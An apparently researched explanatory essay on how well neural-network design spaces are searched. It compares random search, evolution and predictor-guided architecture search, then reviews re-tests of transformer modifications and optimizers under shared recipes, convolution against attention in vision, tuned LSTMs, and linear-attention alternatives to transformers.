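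Random search closes about 84% of the accuracy gap between the average design and the result of training every design. The remaining half a percentage point equals about one in twelve of the errors made by the network it picks. Even training every design doesn't reliably find the one with 94.32% accuracy, because a single validation score is too noisy to identify it.

Evolution beats random search here, which is possible only if designs close to a good one tend to be good too. Wen and colleagues made fuller use of this regularity. They trained 172 random designs, or 0.04% of the space, and fitted a model that predicts accuracy from a design's operations and connections, then trained only the designs with the highest predictions. This method was about 23 times faster than evolution, needing roughly 220 trained designs in total, instead of 5,000, to reach the same test accuracy.

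White and colleagues tested hill-climbing on NAS-Bench-201, a smaller benchmark of 15,625 designs. When scores were averaged over training runs, nearly half of the climbs reached the best design. Random search would have to test about 7,400 designs for the same chance of success. A hill-climber that checks all 24 neighbours at each step would need more than 300 steps to run that many tests, yet no two designs are more than six changes apart. Hill-climbing was far less reliable with noisy scores from single runs, so anyone searching on a small budget has to choose between testing more designs and measuring each one more accurately.

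Complete tables exist only for small spaces, and the evidence for random search is more mixed in larger ones. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, concludes that random search does surprisingly well in several studies but poorly in others that used large spaces. It finds that local search (the field's name for this kind of hill-climbing) is a strong baseline in both small and large spaces. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) compares three search spaces of increasing size and finds that the task gets clearly harder as they grow. Wen and colleagues also tried their predictor on a space of about 6.6 × 10^17 networks for recognising photographs on a phone, where it clearly beat a random search of 256 networks and matched the accuracy of a specialised gradient method.

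The NASNet experiment gave a similar result. With equal computation, reinforcement learning found a network more than one percentage point more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best from random search, and its top 5 and top 25 networks were also better on average. But Zoph and colleagues measured accuracy after only 20 epochs of training, and the gap after full training could be quite different. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy early in training only weakly predicts final accuracy, and the reversal Li and Talwalkar found occurred between 100 and 600 epochs. Elsewhere in the paper, Zoph and colleagues describe random search as only slightly worse.

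Guided search outperforms random search when its scores are accurate and the space has room for improvement. On the benchmarks here, the gain was usually between a few tenths of a point and one point of accuracy. The reduction in training can be much larger, as in the comparison of 220 trained designs with 5,000.

### Who filled the menu

All these results depend on which designs people allowed into the space. Zoph and colleagues chose their 13 operations because they were common in published image networks, and they took random search's respectable performance as a sign that the space was well built. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) objects that the studies favouring random search drew their samples from a space already known to yield good architectures. If nine in ten designs in a space are good, one or two random draws will usually find one. Random search's success there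 doesn't show how common good designs are outside that space.

Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, tested how much the search space matters by replacing it. They point out that the NASNet rules are very restrictive. For instance, every internal node combines exactly two inputs, which excludes most possible wirings. They wired their own networks using random graphs. The version that worked best starts with 32 nodes in a ring, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, then redirects each link to a random node with a probability of 0.75. Every node adds up its inputs and applies the same type of convolution. They drew five networks from each random process and reported the average, without picking the best.

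On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the random networks averaged 79.0% accuracy, against 77.1% for the hand-designed ResNet-50, which needs about the same computation. This comparison somewhat favours the random networks, which had about a quarter more weights and an extra technique against overfitting. A stronger hand-designed network, ResNeXt-50, reached 78.4%. The best networks from architecture search reached 82.7% or more, against 81.6% for a larger random network, but they used about 50% more computation and were trained for longer.

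Networks from the same random process differed very little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 points, while the worst process averaged about three points below the best. Choosing a good process therefore mattered far more than choosing a good network from it. Xie and colleagues conclude that human effort has moved from designing networks to designing the procedures that generate them, and that machine learning has not been automated.

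Yang and colleagues deliberately made the operations in the DARTS space worse, replacing its efficient convolutions with plain ones, some of them very large. Across 56 random designs, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. When they trained eight random DARTS architectures with every available training improvement, the best reached 98.15% accuracy, just 0.25 points below the record at the time.

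Both experiments show that networks somewhat outside the standard menus of design choices can also perform well, but neither sampled from the space of all networks. Yang and colleagues kept the hand-designed arrangement of the cells, which they credit for keeping the loss small. Xie and colleagues kept the division into stages that shrink the image step by step, and the familiar combination of convolution and normalisation at every node. Random search has been less efficient in spaces with more bad options, such as NAS-Bench-101 and Bergstra and Bengio's wider hyperparameter space.

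A fixed set of operations also limits what a search can discover. None of NASNet's 13 operations is attention, which lets each part of an input draw on any other part. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, so no search of that space could have produced a transformer, however good the method. Searches over transformers, such as the one that produced the Evolved Transformer, came after people had invented attention.

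Radosavovic and colleagues drew a practical lesson from this and treated the search space itself as a design that people can refine in steps. This only works if improvements to a space carry over to other tasks. There is some evidence that they do, since Yu and colleagues note that samples from a given space produce similar statistics on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But refining existing spaces still starts from what people know, so it gives little information about how common good designs are far from known ones.

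The objection is limited because people found these search spaces by trying designs and keeping what worked. The good regions were therefore reachable from at least one starting point. The NAS experiments can't show how much effort that took or how many other good regions remain to be found, because they start after people had chosen the search space.

### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these methods and disagree about which are best. Shukla and colleagues group them into those that sample architectures, such as evolution and reinforcement learning, and those that adjust architecture and weights together by gradients, such as DARTS. They conclude from published results that the gradient methods are generally more accurate and efficient. That conclusion is weaker than one from a controlled comparison, since results from different papers can't be compared unless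 the training pipeline is the same, as Lindauer and Hutter warn. Researchers also still use randomly wired networks. *Application of discrete Ricci curvature in pruning randomly wired neural networks* (2025) removes connections from them in a study of chest X-rays.

The larger change is that language models now do part of the search. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), a small language model proposes varied architectures until one scores well enough, and then a larger model refines the best candidates using their results. The models still have to assemble each network from predefined groups of components, so this changes the search strategy without changing the available components.

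*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) goes further by having an AI planner define the search space. The planner divides an architecture into 10 to 20 slots and lists four to eight alternatives for each, giving between about a million and 10^18 combinations. An evolutionary search then starts from a population of 16: one initial design, five copies with one slot changed, five with two slots changed and five random combinations. Most of the population is therefore close to a design the system already has, on the assumption that small changes can lead to better designs. The search tests at most 160 designs with shortened training and retrains the best eight in full.

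The system's experiments include a version that starts from 16 random designs, which helps to separate the value of the search from that of the menu. With so few tests, the menu probably matters a great deal. Even 160 random draws have a 96% chance of including a design from the top 2%, so a search method can improve little on random draws if the planner fills the menu with good alternatives, and it has few good designs to find if the alternatives are bad.

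## Published improvements re-tested under one training recipe

Automated architecture search chooses among options that people have specified. People also search the design space themselves by changing one part of a network, comparing the result with a standard version, and publishing if it is better. If the reports were reliable and the gains transferred, a designer could build a much better network just by combining published changes.

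Several groups have re-tested published changes by putting many of them into one codebase, training them all the same way and comparing them with one baseline. Most of the changes did not clearly help. This could mean that real improvements are rare, that the original comparisons were poor, or that the re-tests were unfair to new ideas.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these re-tests concern the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each with two main blocks.

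The attention block lets each token use information from the others. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token, then compares one token's query with the keys of the other tokens to give each of them a score. The softmax function, which DARTS also uses to blend operations, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token's output is the weighted average of the values.

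The feedforward block then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's numbers by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

Two further parts keep a deep stack of layers trainable. Normalization rescales the numbers so that they neither explode nor vanish. A residual connection adds each block's input x to its output:

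output = x + block(norm(x)).

The block therefore only has to learn a correction to x. Researchers have proposed changes to all of these parts.

### The 2021 re-test

By 2020 researchers had proposed many changes to the transformer, but the most widely used models included few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, reimplemented more than 40 of them. Their baseline had 223 million weights. They used the same settings for nearly every variant, kept either the number of weights or the computation roughly constant, and trained each model on about 34 billion tokens. They tested each model on language understanding, summarization and question answering, and separately trained it to translate English into German. To measure how much results varied between runs, they trained every variant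 five times for the first eighth of the run. At that point the baseline had a loss of 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. Five of those 15 are versions of the gated activation, which multiplies two transformed copies of the input. The best of them, SwiGLU, cut the early loss to 2.127, a drop of eleven standard deviations, with almost no slowdown. The Evolved Transformer, which an evolutionary architecture search produced, finished with a slightly higher loss than the ordinary transformer, 1.863 against 1.838.

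Narang and colleagues sort the successful changes into three groups:

- small changes, such as a different activation or a simpler normalization;
- changes that make the model larger or slower;
- ideas that came out of Mesh TensorFlow, the code library they used for the re-test.

The last group suggests that gains depend on details of the code in which they were first found, but the groups overlap, which weakens that inference. Among the ideas from the same library, the strongest were the mixture of experts, with about three times as many weights as the baseline, and the Switch Transformer, with about five times as many, though both use only some of their weights for each token. The remaining idea, the Synthesizer, cut the final loss only from 1.838 to 1.828 in its best versions, and the early losses of those versions were within the noise.

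Fixed settings could also have hurt changes that need different ones. Narang and colleagues examined this for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly instead of stacking different layers. Its early loss was 2.40. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two did better than the original settings. The best reached 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182. The improvement came from cutting the number of repetitions from 16 to 2 and enlarging the model slightly, which removes most of what made the design distinctive. This single case is weak evidence about the 50 other variants, but it does show that tuning isn't enough to make every design competitive.

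Coding errors are a less likely explanation. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied said the code was correct.

### The 2026 re-test

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the test with different changes and larger models. They tested 19 changes, a few of them combinations, and count 20 methods because they include the unmodified baseline. The baseline already includes SwiGLU and the simpler normalization that did well in 2021.

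Every model had about 1.2 billion weights and trained on 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer and settings. The computation per step never differed from the baseline's by more than 0.13%. The main score was the average accuracy on 12 tasks, such as reading comprehension and commonsense questions. Three baseline runs with different seeds scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, which gives a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. For each change, Zhao and colleagues calculated

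z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208,

the number of standard deviations between it and the average baseline. If a change does nothing, z should fall outside the range from −2 to 2 only about 5% of the time. Six changes scored above 2, six below −2 and seven in between.

However, running nineteen tests makes a false alarm more likely. If no change had any effect and each test had a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one apparent effect would be 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change does nothing.) A change called QK-Norm has a z of 2.51 and a p-value of 0.012, which looks convincing alone but becomes 0.23 after the correction. HybridNorm's p-value rises from 0.0014 to 0.027 and Softpick's from 0.000008 to 0.00015, so they are the only two improvements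 that stay below 0.05. Five of the six harmful changes also stay below that threshold.

The table gives the main results, with differences from the baseline in percentage points.

| Change | What it alters | Difference at 1.2 billion | Corrected p-value | Difference at 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | sets below-average attention weights to zero | +0.93 | 0.00015 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | normalizes after the feedforward block | +0.67 | 0.027 | diverged |
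| QK-Norm | normalizes queries and keys | +0.53 | 0.23 | +1.39 |
| Sandwich Norm | normalizes before and after each block | +0.51 | 0.27 | +0.99 |
| ReLU² | uses a squared activation | +0.49 | 0.35 | +0.93 |
| Selective Attention | lets attention mask out some tokens | +0.45 | 0.61 | +1.07 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | combines QK-Norm with another gated activation | +0.34 | 1.00 | +1.69 |
| Selective + QK-Norm | combines the two | +0.23 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
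| HyperConnections | adds a parallel residual path | −2.03 | below 0.001 | diverged |
| AttnRes | replaces the residual sum with a learned mix of layers | −6.11 | below 0.001 | −6.67 |
| SSMax | rescales attention scores before softmax | −6.21 | below 0.001 | diverged |
| Sigmoid Attention | replaces softmax, so weights need not add up to one | −16.12 | below 0.001 | −18.03 |

Even the count of two improvements may be too high, because the correction treats 0.208 as the exact noise level, although it comes from only three runs. A t-test accounts for that uncertainty. Pooling the noise from the study's nine repeated runs, three each of the baseline, QK-Norm and Softpick, gives corrected p-values of about 0.01 for Softpick and 0.25 for HybridNorm, so only Softpick clearly passes. A change that fails such a strict test may still be useful, because the Bonferroni correction guards against false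 alarms but misses many modest, real gains.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the baseline and 12 of the changes at a larger size, 3 billion weights, again without retuning. Three of the 12 diverged, meaning training became unstable and broke down. One was HybridNorm, which failed with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Normalizing after a block is known to let the numbers inside a network grow with depth, and the larger model has 28 layers instead of 24.

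The rest of the 3-billion results are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. All seven promising changes that completed training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Their average advantage more than doubled, from 0.50 points at the smaller size to 1.17. But all seven comparisons use the same single baseline run, so an unlucky seed in that run would make every change look better than it is. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the noise at 3 billion. If it is about the same as at 1.2 billion, a gap of 1.17 points is more than five standard deviations, which bad luck is unlikely to explain. Two more baseline runs would do much to settle whether the baseline was unlucky.

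The seven changes ranked quite differently at the two model sizes. Softpick ranked first at 1.2 billion parameters but sixth at 3 billion, where the top three versions all included QK-Norm. The rank correlation between the two sizes was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven methods. A small test may therefore show whether a change helps, but not which of several helpful changes is best.

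The choice of score also affects how harmful a change appears. Sigmoid Attention ended with a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, yet its accuracy fell by 16 points. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage and often has to look back to find it, accuracy dropped from 42% to almost zero. The increase in loss was still noticeable, at about five times the size of the reduction from QK-Norm. But AttnRes, whose loss rose by 13%, lost only six points of accuracy. In the 2021 re-test, loss tracked the language-understanding score fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.87 in absolute value. A search guided only by loss would probably reject the worst failures, but it could badly misjudge their size.

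### Optimizers against a tuned baseline

These architecture studies used the same training settings for every design. Optimizer studies have more often tuned the settings for each optimizer, which makes them a fairer test of the ideas.

In an early example, *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig listed more than a hundred optimizers and compared 15 popular ones on eight problems, using four tuning budgets and four learning-rate schedules, for a total of 53,760 training runs. No optimizer was best in every test, and the established Adam remained competitive with newer ones. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. They warned that the field was in danger of being "drowned by noise", because switching optimizers changed the results about as much as changing one optimizer's settings or random seed.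 Their problems did not include transformers, so the results are weak evidence about today's language models.

Language models have usually been trained with the optimizer AdamW, a variant of Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. Muon (2024) and related methods such as SOAP and Shampoo instead transform the gradients of a whole matrix of weights together. Papers introducing a new optimizer have typically claimed that it trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

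Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten rivals to AdamW after tuning every optimizer, including AdamW, separately. They tuned by a form of hill-climbing in which they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training data and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to reach the rival's loss. If the rival uses 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3x.

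In the re-test, no rival optimizer trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the rivals' claimed advantage had come from weak baselines. Many papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made that baseline up to twice as fast, an improvement as large as most of the claimed gains. SOAP's developers had tuned their baseline independently, and their claim of a 1.4 times speedup was among the closest to what the re-test found.

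Another source of error was comparing optimizers before training had finished. Training normally ends with a gradual reduction of the learning rate, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross during that phase, so the optimizer that is ahead halfway through may not be ahead at the end.

The advantage also appeared to shrink as models grew. The best optimizers were 1.4x as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion weights but about 1.1x at 1.2 billion. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

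Later work suggests that much of this decline came from the settings. At 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues had mostly predicted good settings from smaller models because a full search would have taken too much computation. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for how each optimizer's learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) should change with a model's width and depth. With these rules, the speedups from Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but they quickly vanished when the rules were incorrect. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in computation, so a small tuning error can hide a large speedup or create a false one.

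Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, recovered some of the lost advantage in another way. Their method, Hyperball, holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball had a speedup of 20–30% over AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. At 8 billion, it finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, though they chose the settings for both by hand. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reports that ordinary Muon behaves like a Hyperball-style optimizer when given a different learning-rate schedule. If so, better tuning of ordinary Muon could have produced part of the gain.

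### Why gains shrink or disappear

Unequal tuning is the explanation best supported by the data, at least for optimizers. A team that tunes its own idea but copies old settings for the baseline will overstate the gain, while a re-test that gives every idea the baseline's settings will tend to understate it. For example, Wen and colleagues found that an optimizer called Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for the similar AdamW. When they tuned both the new optimizers and the baseline, the gains were smaller than most original claims but still above zero.

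For architectures, nobody has tuned both the baseline and the modified design this thoroughly, so some of the failures may be due to the recipe. Zhao and colleagues suggest this for LayerScale, which multiplies each block's contribution by an adjustable factor that starts at 0.0001. The contribution may have grown too slowly under the shared settings. They also tested simplified versions of Selective Attention and HyperConnections, because the full versions didn't fit their shared code. Narang and colleagues argue that if the settings were the problem, at least a few changes would have happened to work well with them, but very few improved performance. This argument has some force, but it is weaker because the settings were already known to suit the baseline.

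Noise and selective reporting can make useless changes look like improvements. Suppose 20 teams each test a useless change, using one run of the new design and one of the baseline. With the noise Zhao and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion weights, the luckiest team would see an average gain of about 0.55 points. That is larger than the measured gain of every change in their study except Softpick and HybridNorm. If only that team publishes, the literature contains one reported improvement and no record of the other 19 attempts. Scores on single tasks are noisier than averages. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, its average score moved by 0.01 points, but its score on a set of yes-or-no questions rose by 2.9.

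Papers sometimes document the problem in their own results. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports that the seed used for a comparison at 123 million weights was unusually good for its design and unusually bad for the alternative. The design's apparently consistent lead came from that seed. The number of failed ideas that are never published is harder to estimate. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies rarely report which architectural ideas they abandoned, while academic groups often test at a single small scale against inconsistent baselines. It proposes a public archive in which researchers would record failed trials too.

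Some gains depend on the setting, even with careful tuning. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five optimizers at several batch sizes (the amount of data used in each weight update), retuning each one every time. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million Shampoo was best and SOAP came third. Dang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the gradients. Small batches give noisy gradients, and an optimizer that reshapes them aggressively can amplify the noise, while with large batches the same reshaping helps.

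Batch size may also explain why two careful benchmarks disagreed. Semenov and colleagues found that the optimizers AdEMAMix and MARS beat Muon, while Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat MARS. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, and Wen and colleagues with at least 0.4 million. Training length also matters. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Muon led when the amount of data was modest for the model's size, but SOAP and another method overtook it with eight times as much. The rankings do not depend entirely on these settings, though, as *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) cites another benchmark in which Muon was the most consistent top performer.

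The effect of an architectural change plausibly depends on model size too, but the evidence is weaker. HybridNorm's instability is the clearest case, since it recurred with every seed and has a known mechanism. Two of the changes that failed at 1.2 billion weights, HyperConnections and AttnRes, had reportedly helped in much larger models (671 billion weights for HyperConnections, according to Zhao and colleagues). Both reports involve mixtures of experts, so a re-test on a small, ordinary transformer can't show whether the original claims were wrong. It does show that a designer working at 1 to 3 billion weights shouldn't expect to benefit from these changes without further work.

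The data count against a strict version of the remaining explanation, that the standard transformer is already so close to a local optimum that nearly every small change makes it worse. In 2021, a different activation and a simpler normalization both improved the baseline with little extra compute, and both are now part of it. In 2026, QK-Norm and several other changes seemed to improve the new baseline. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes testing changes one at a time on a model with 1.5 billion weights and then combining the successful ones. The resulting design matched the loss of an established open model, OLMo2, with 46% less training data at 1 billion weights and 30% less at 7 billion. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and it covered only the first 20,000 steps of training, but gains of that size would be surprising if the standard design were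 already at a local optimum.

The evidence suggests that most changes still available near the standard design bring only small improvements. In small experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, changes to activations and positional encodings gave little improvement, and changes to normalization or the optimizer gave less than 2x. Small improvements are hard to distinguish from noise, which is also why weak baselines and lucky seeds have misled so many papers.

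In Luuk's model, described earlier, the number of tests per improvement depends on the fraction of candidate changes that help. In 2021, 15 of 51 published changes helped, as measured by pretraining loss. In 2026, 6 of 19 helped before the correction for multiple tests, and one or two did after it. Researchers had already selected these changes as promising, so the fraction among arbitrary changes must be lower. Testing is still practical at 1.2 billion weights despite the low success rate. One run takes about 16 hours on a machine with eight accelerator chips, so a single machine could test all 19 changes in less than two weeks, or in about five and a half weeks with three seeds per change.

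## Different architectures, similar performance

The re-tests in the previous section changed one part of a transformer at a time, so they covered only designs close to it. Comparing networks that work on different principles gives some idea of how common good designs are further away. If good designs were rare, networks from separate lines of research would usually differ a lot in quality, even after careful tuning and equal training. If these networks perform about equally, several distant regions of the design space must contain good designs.

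### Convolution and attention in vision

A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring pixels, so a network needs many layers to combine information from opposite corners of an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each patch as a token. Attention lets every patch draw on every other patch, starting in the first layer. Convolution therefore builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, which a vision transformer has to learn from data.

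Early evidence favoured attention over convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared seven ResNets, which are convolutional, with six vision transformers, which use attention, after training on a very large set of photographs. The transformers needed between a quarter and half as much computation to reach the same accuracy, averaged over five data sets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) later introduced ConvNeXt, a ResNet updated with several features of vision transformers but still built around convolution. It matched or outperformed Swin Transformers (a popular type of vision transformer) of similar size, including after training on a larger data set, and ran slightly faster.

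Smith, Brock and colleagues ran the largest test in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained an unchanged NFNet, a convolutional design from 2021, on about four billion labelled images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. They tuned the learning rate separately for each length of training. The table compares their largest network with published vision transformers, after a final round of training on ImageNet.

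| Network | Central operation | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v4 core-hours | TPU-v3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolution | 90.3% | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | attention | 90.2% | about 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | attention | 90.3% | about 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | attention | 90.45% | about 280,000 | over 500,000 |

The accuracies are almost the same, and the ranking by compute time depends on the chip. NFNet needs the least time on TPU-v4, the chip its developers had optimized it for. On the older TPU-v3, it needs more time than two of the three transformers. (The paper prints 250 hours for this case, evidently a slip for 250,000.) *CoAtNet* (2021) reports 90.88%, slightly higher than any of these, for a network that mixes both operations.

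Smith and colleagues trained only the convolutional networks and took the transformers' accuracies from other papers, which had used a somewhat smaller set of images. The comparison is therefore less controlled than the table suggests, but it still shows that the transformers' twofold to fourfold advantage in 2020 was not inherent to attention.

### Tuned LSTMs and the shape of transformers

Older comparisons of language models are now mainly of historical interest, but one shows the effect of tuning especially clearly. Before transformers, most language models were recurrent, meaning they read one token at a time and kept a running summary of fixed size. The standard version was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which uses gates to control how much of the summary to keep and how much to overwrite. By 2017, researchers had reported better results with two newer designs, the recurrent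 highway network and a cell that an automated architecture search had picked from thousands of candidates.

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared all three using the same number of weights and the same automatic tuner. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) for networks of 24 to 28 million weights.

| Design | Earlier result, Penn Treebank | After tuning, Penn Treebank | After tuning, WikiText-2 |
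|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Architecture-search cell | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. Its improvement of almost 11 points on Penn Treebank was much larger than the remaining gap between the three designs. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network gained less because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently set a new record on Penn Treebank with an ordinary LSTM.

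Melis and colleagues overstate how closely the three designs match. They estimate that a perplexity difference of 1.0 is larger than the noise, and on WikiText-2 the highway network was almost 10 points behind. Good settings were easy to find, though, and the tuner needed about 1,500 trials to find them. When the researchers restricted each setting to a range of 15–25% around its best value, the vast majority of combinations came within 3 points of the best perplexity. The LSTM's success did not last, since transformers pulled ahead of it as models grew.

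Transformers turned out to be tolerant in another way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied the shape of a transformer while holding its size roughly constant. Leaving out the weights that represent the vocabulary, a transformer has about

N ≈ 12 × (number of layers) × (width)²

weights, so a designer can trade depth against width. Kaplan and colleagues found that the ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold with little effect on loss. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or very extreme shapes did much worse.

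A 3% difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in computation. In the same study, loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, so making up a 3% difference takes 1.03^(1/0.05), or about 1.8 times as much computation. The result shows that a designer who guesses the shape badly will still get a working model, which hill-climbing requires. But finding a better shape could help as much as many published improvements.

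Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, dispute that shape matters so little. Their model with 64 layers and a width of 2,816 ended with a loss of 2.417, against 2.298 for one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The deeper model had about 7% fewer parameters, too small a difference to explain the gap. However, they trained each model once and used the same learning rate for every shape, even though Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate changes with width and depth. Fahim and Karim's results for smaller models are also uneven. At a width of 512, going from 16 to 24 layers made performance worse, but going from 24 to 32 improved it. The study is weak evidence that shape matters more, though a well-tuned version could settle the question.

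### Architectures that fall behind

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, found much larger differences when they moved further from the standard design. They trained more than 100 models from ten families, with between 15 million and 40 billion weights, on the same text for the same number of steps. Increasing the ordinary transformer from 223 million to 738 million weights cut its loss from 1.75 to 1.61. The same increase cut the loss only from 2.23 to 2.16 for the Performer, an early attempt to reduce the computation attention requires. ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, got worse at language tasks as it grew.

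No family improved as quickly with added computation as the ordinary transformer, although some had a lower loss at particular sizes. The Evolved Transformer, for instance, was competitive at the smallest sizes but fell behind at larger ones, so a search that tested only small models could have chosen it.

Some designs with equal loss also differed greatly in task performance. The three models below all reached a loss of 1.61. The Funnel Transformer shortens its input as it passes through the layers. The MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned mixing of positions that doesn't depend on the content of the text.

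| Model | Weights | Loss | GLUE score | SuperGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.7 billion | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 |
| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks, many of which require comparing two passages. Tay and colleagues suggest that designs without attention over the input are poorly suited to this. Zhao and colleagues' sigmoid attention is a similar case within the transformer family, with slightly higher loss but far lower accuracy.

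Tay and colleagues used one training recipe for all the families and did not tune each separately, so the results may exaggerate the differences, as the early LSTM comparisons did. But unequal tuning probably doesn't explain the MLP-Mixer's results, because that model reached the same loss as the transformer and still did far worse on the tasks.

### Replacing attention with a fixed-size memory

Most of today's serious alternatives to the transformer try to avoid the growth in computation and memory that attention requires as a text gets longer. A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new query with all the stored keys, so the computation for a whole text grows with the square of its length, and the memory grows in proportion to it.

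Linear attention stores a single matrix S instead, whose size never changes. For each token, with key k, value v and query q, it computes

S ← αS + v·kᵀ, output = S·q,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that makes older information fade. Suppose that values are single numbers, that keys have two coordinates, and that nothing fades. Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) makes S equal to (5, 0), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. Storing 4 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) changes S to (7.4, 3.2). The first query now returns 7.4, so the second item has distorted the memory of the first.

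The main variants differ in how they update S:

- Gated linear attention (GLA) computes a separate α for each coordinate of the key from the current token.
- Mamba-2 belongs to the state-space models, which describe a sequence by a hidden state that evolves over time. Its update has the form above, with a single α that depends on the token.
- Gated DeltaNet first looks up what S already returns for the new key and then writes only the correction. In the example, the second key already returns 3, so it adds only the missing 1. S becomes (5.6, 0.8), and the first query returns 5.6 instead of 7.4.

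A hybrid uses one of these mechanisms in some layers and attention in the others. Another option that takes little compute is sliding-window attention, in which each token can only draw on a fixed number of recent tokens.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) contains the most careful comparison of these designs, with 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Each model was trained with the two or three learning rates that did best in a wider search. Each run at the largest size cost about $100,000. The baseline was Llama, a standard transformer. The linear models all had the same memory size and divided their weights between their parts in the same way. GLA5 and GDN2 are Allen-Zhu's improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet. The table shows the models with 8 billion weights.

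| Model | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | WikiText perplexity | Questions about a supplied passage | BabiLong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.9 | 9.60 | 64.7 | 51.3 |
| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 9.36 | 61.4 | 39.2 |
| GLA5 | 67.6 | 9.47 | 61.0 | 44.8 |
| GDN2 | 68.0 | 9.38 | 61.3 | 42.7 |

On the standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense, the four designs are within 1.1 points of each other. For comparison, increasing Llama from 3 to 8 billion weights raised its average by 4.6 points. The linear models also predict ordinary text slightly better. The last two columns, which test the use of information in the input, give the opposite ranking. (BabiLong hides facts needed for simple reasoning in longer texts.)

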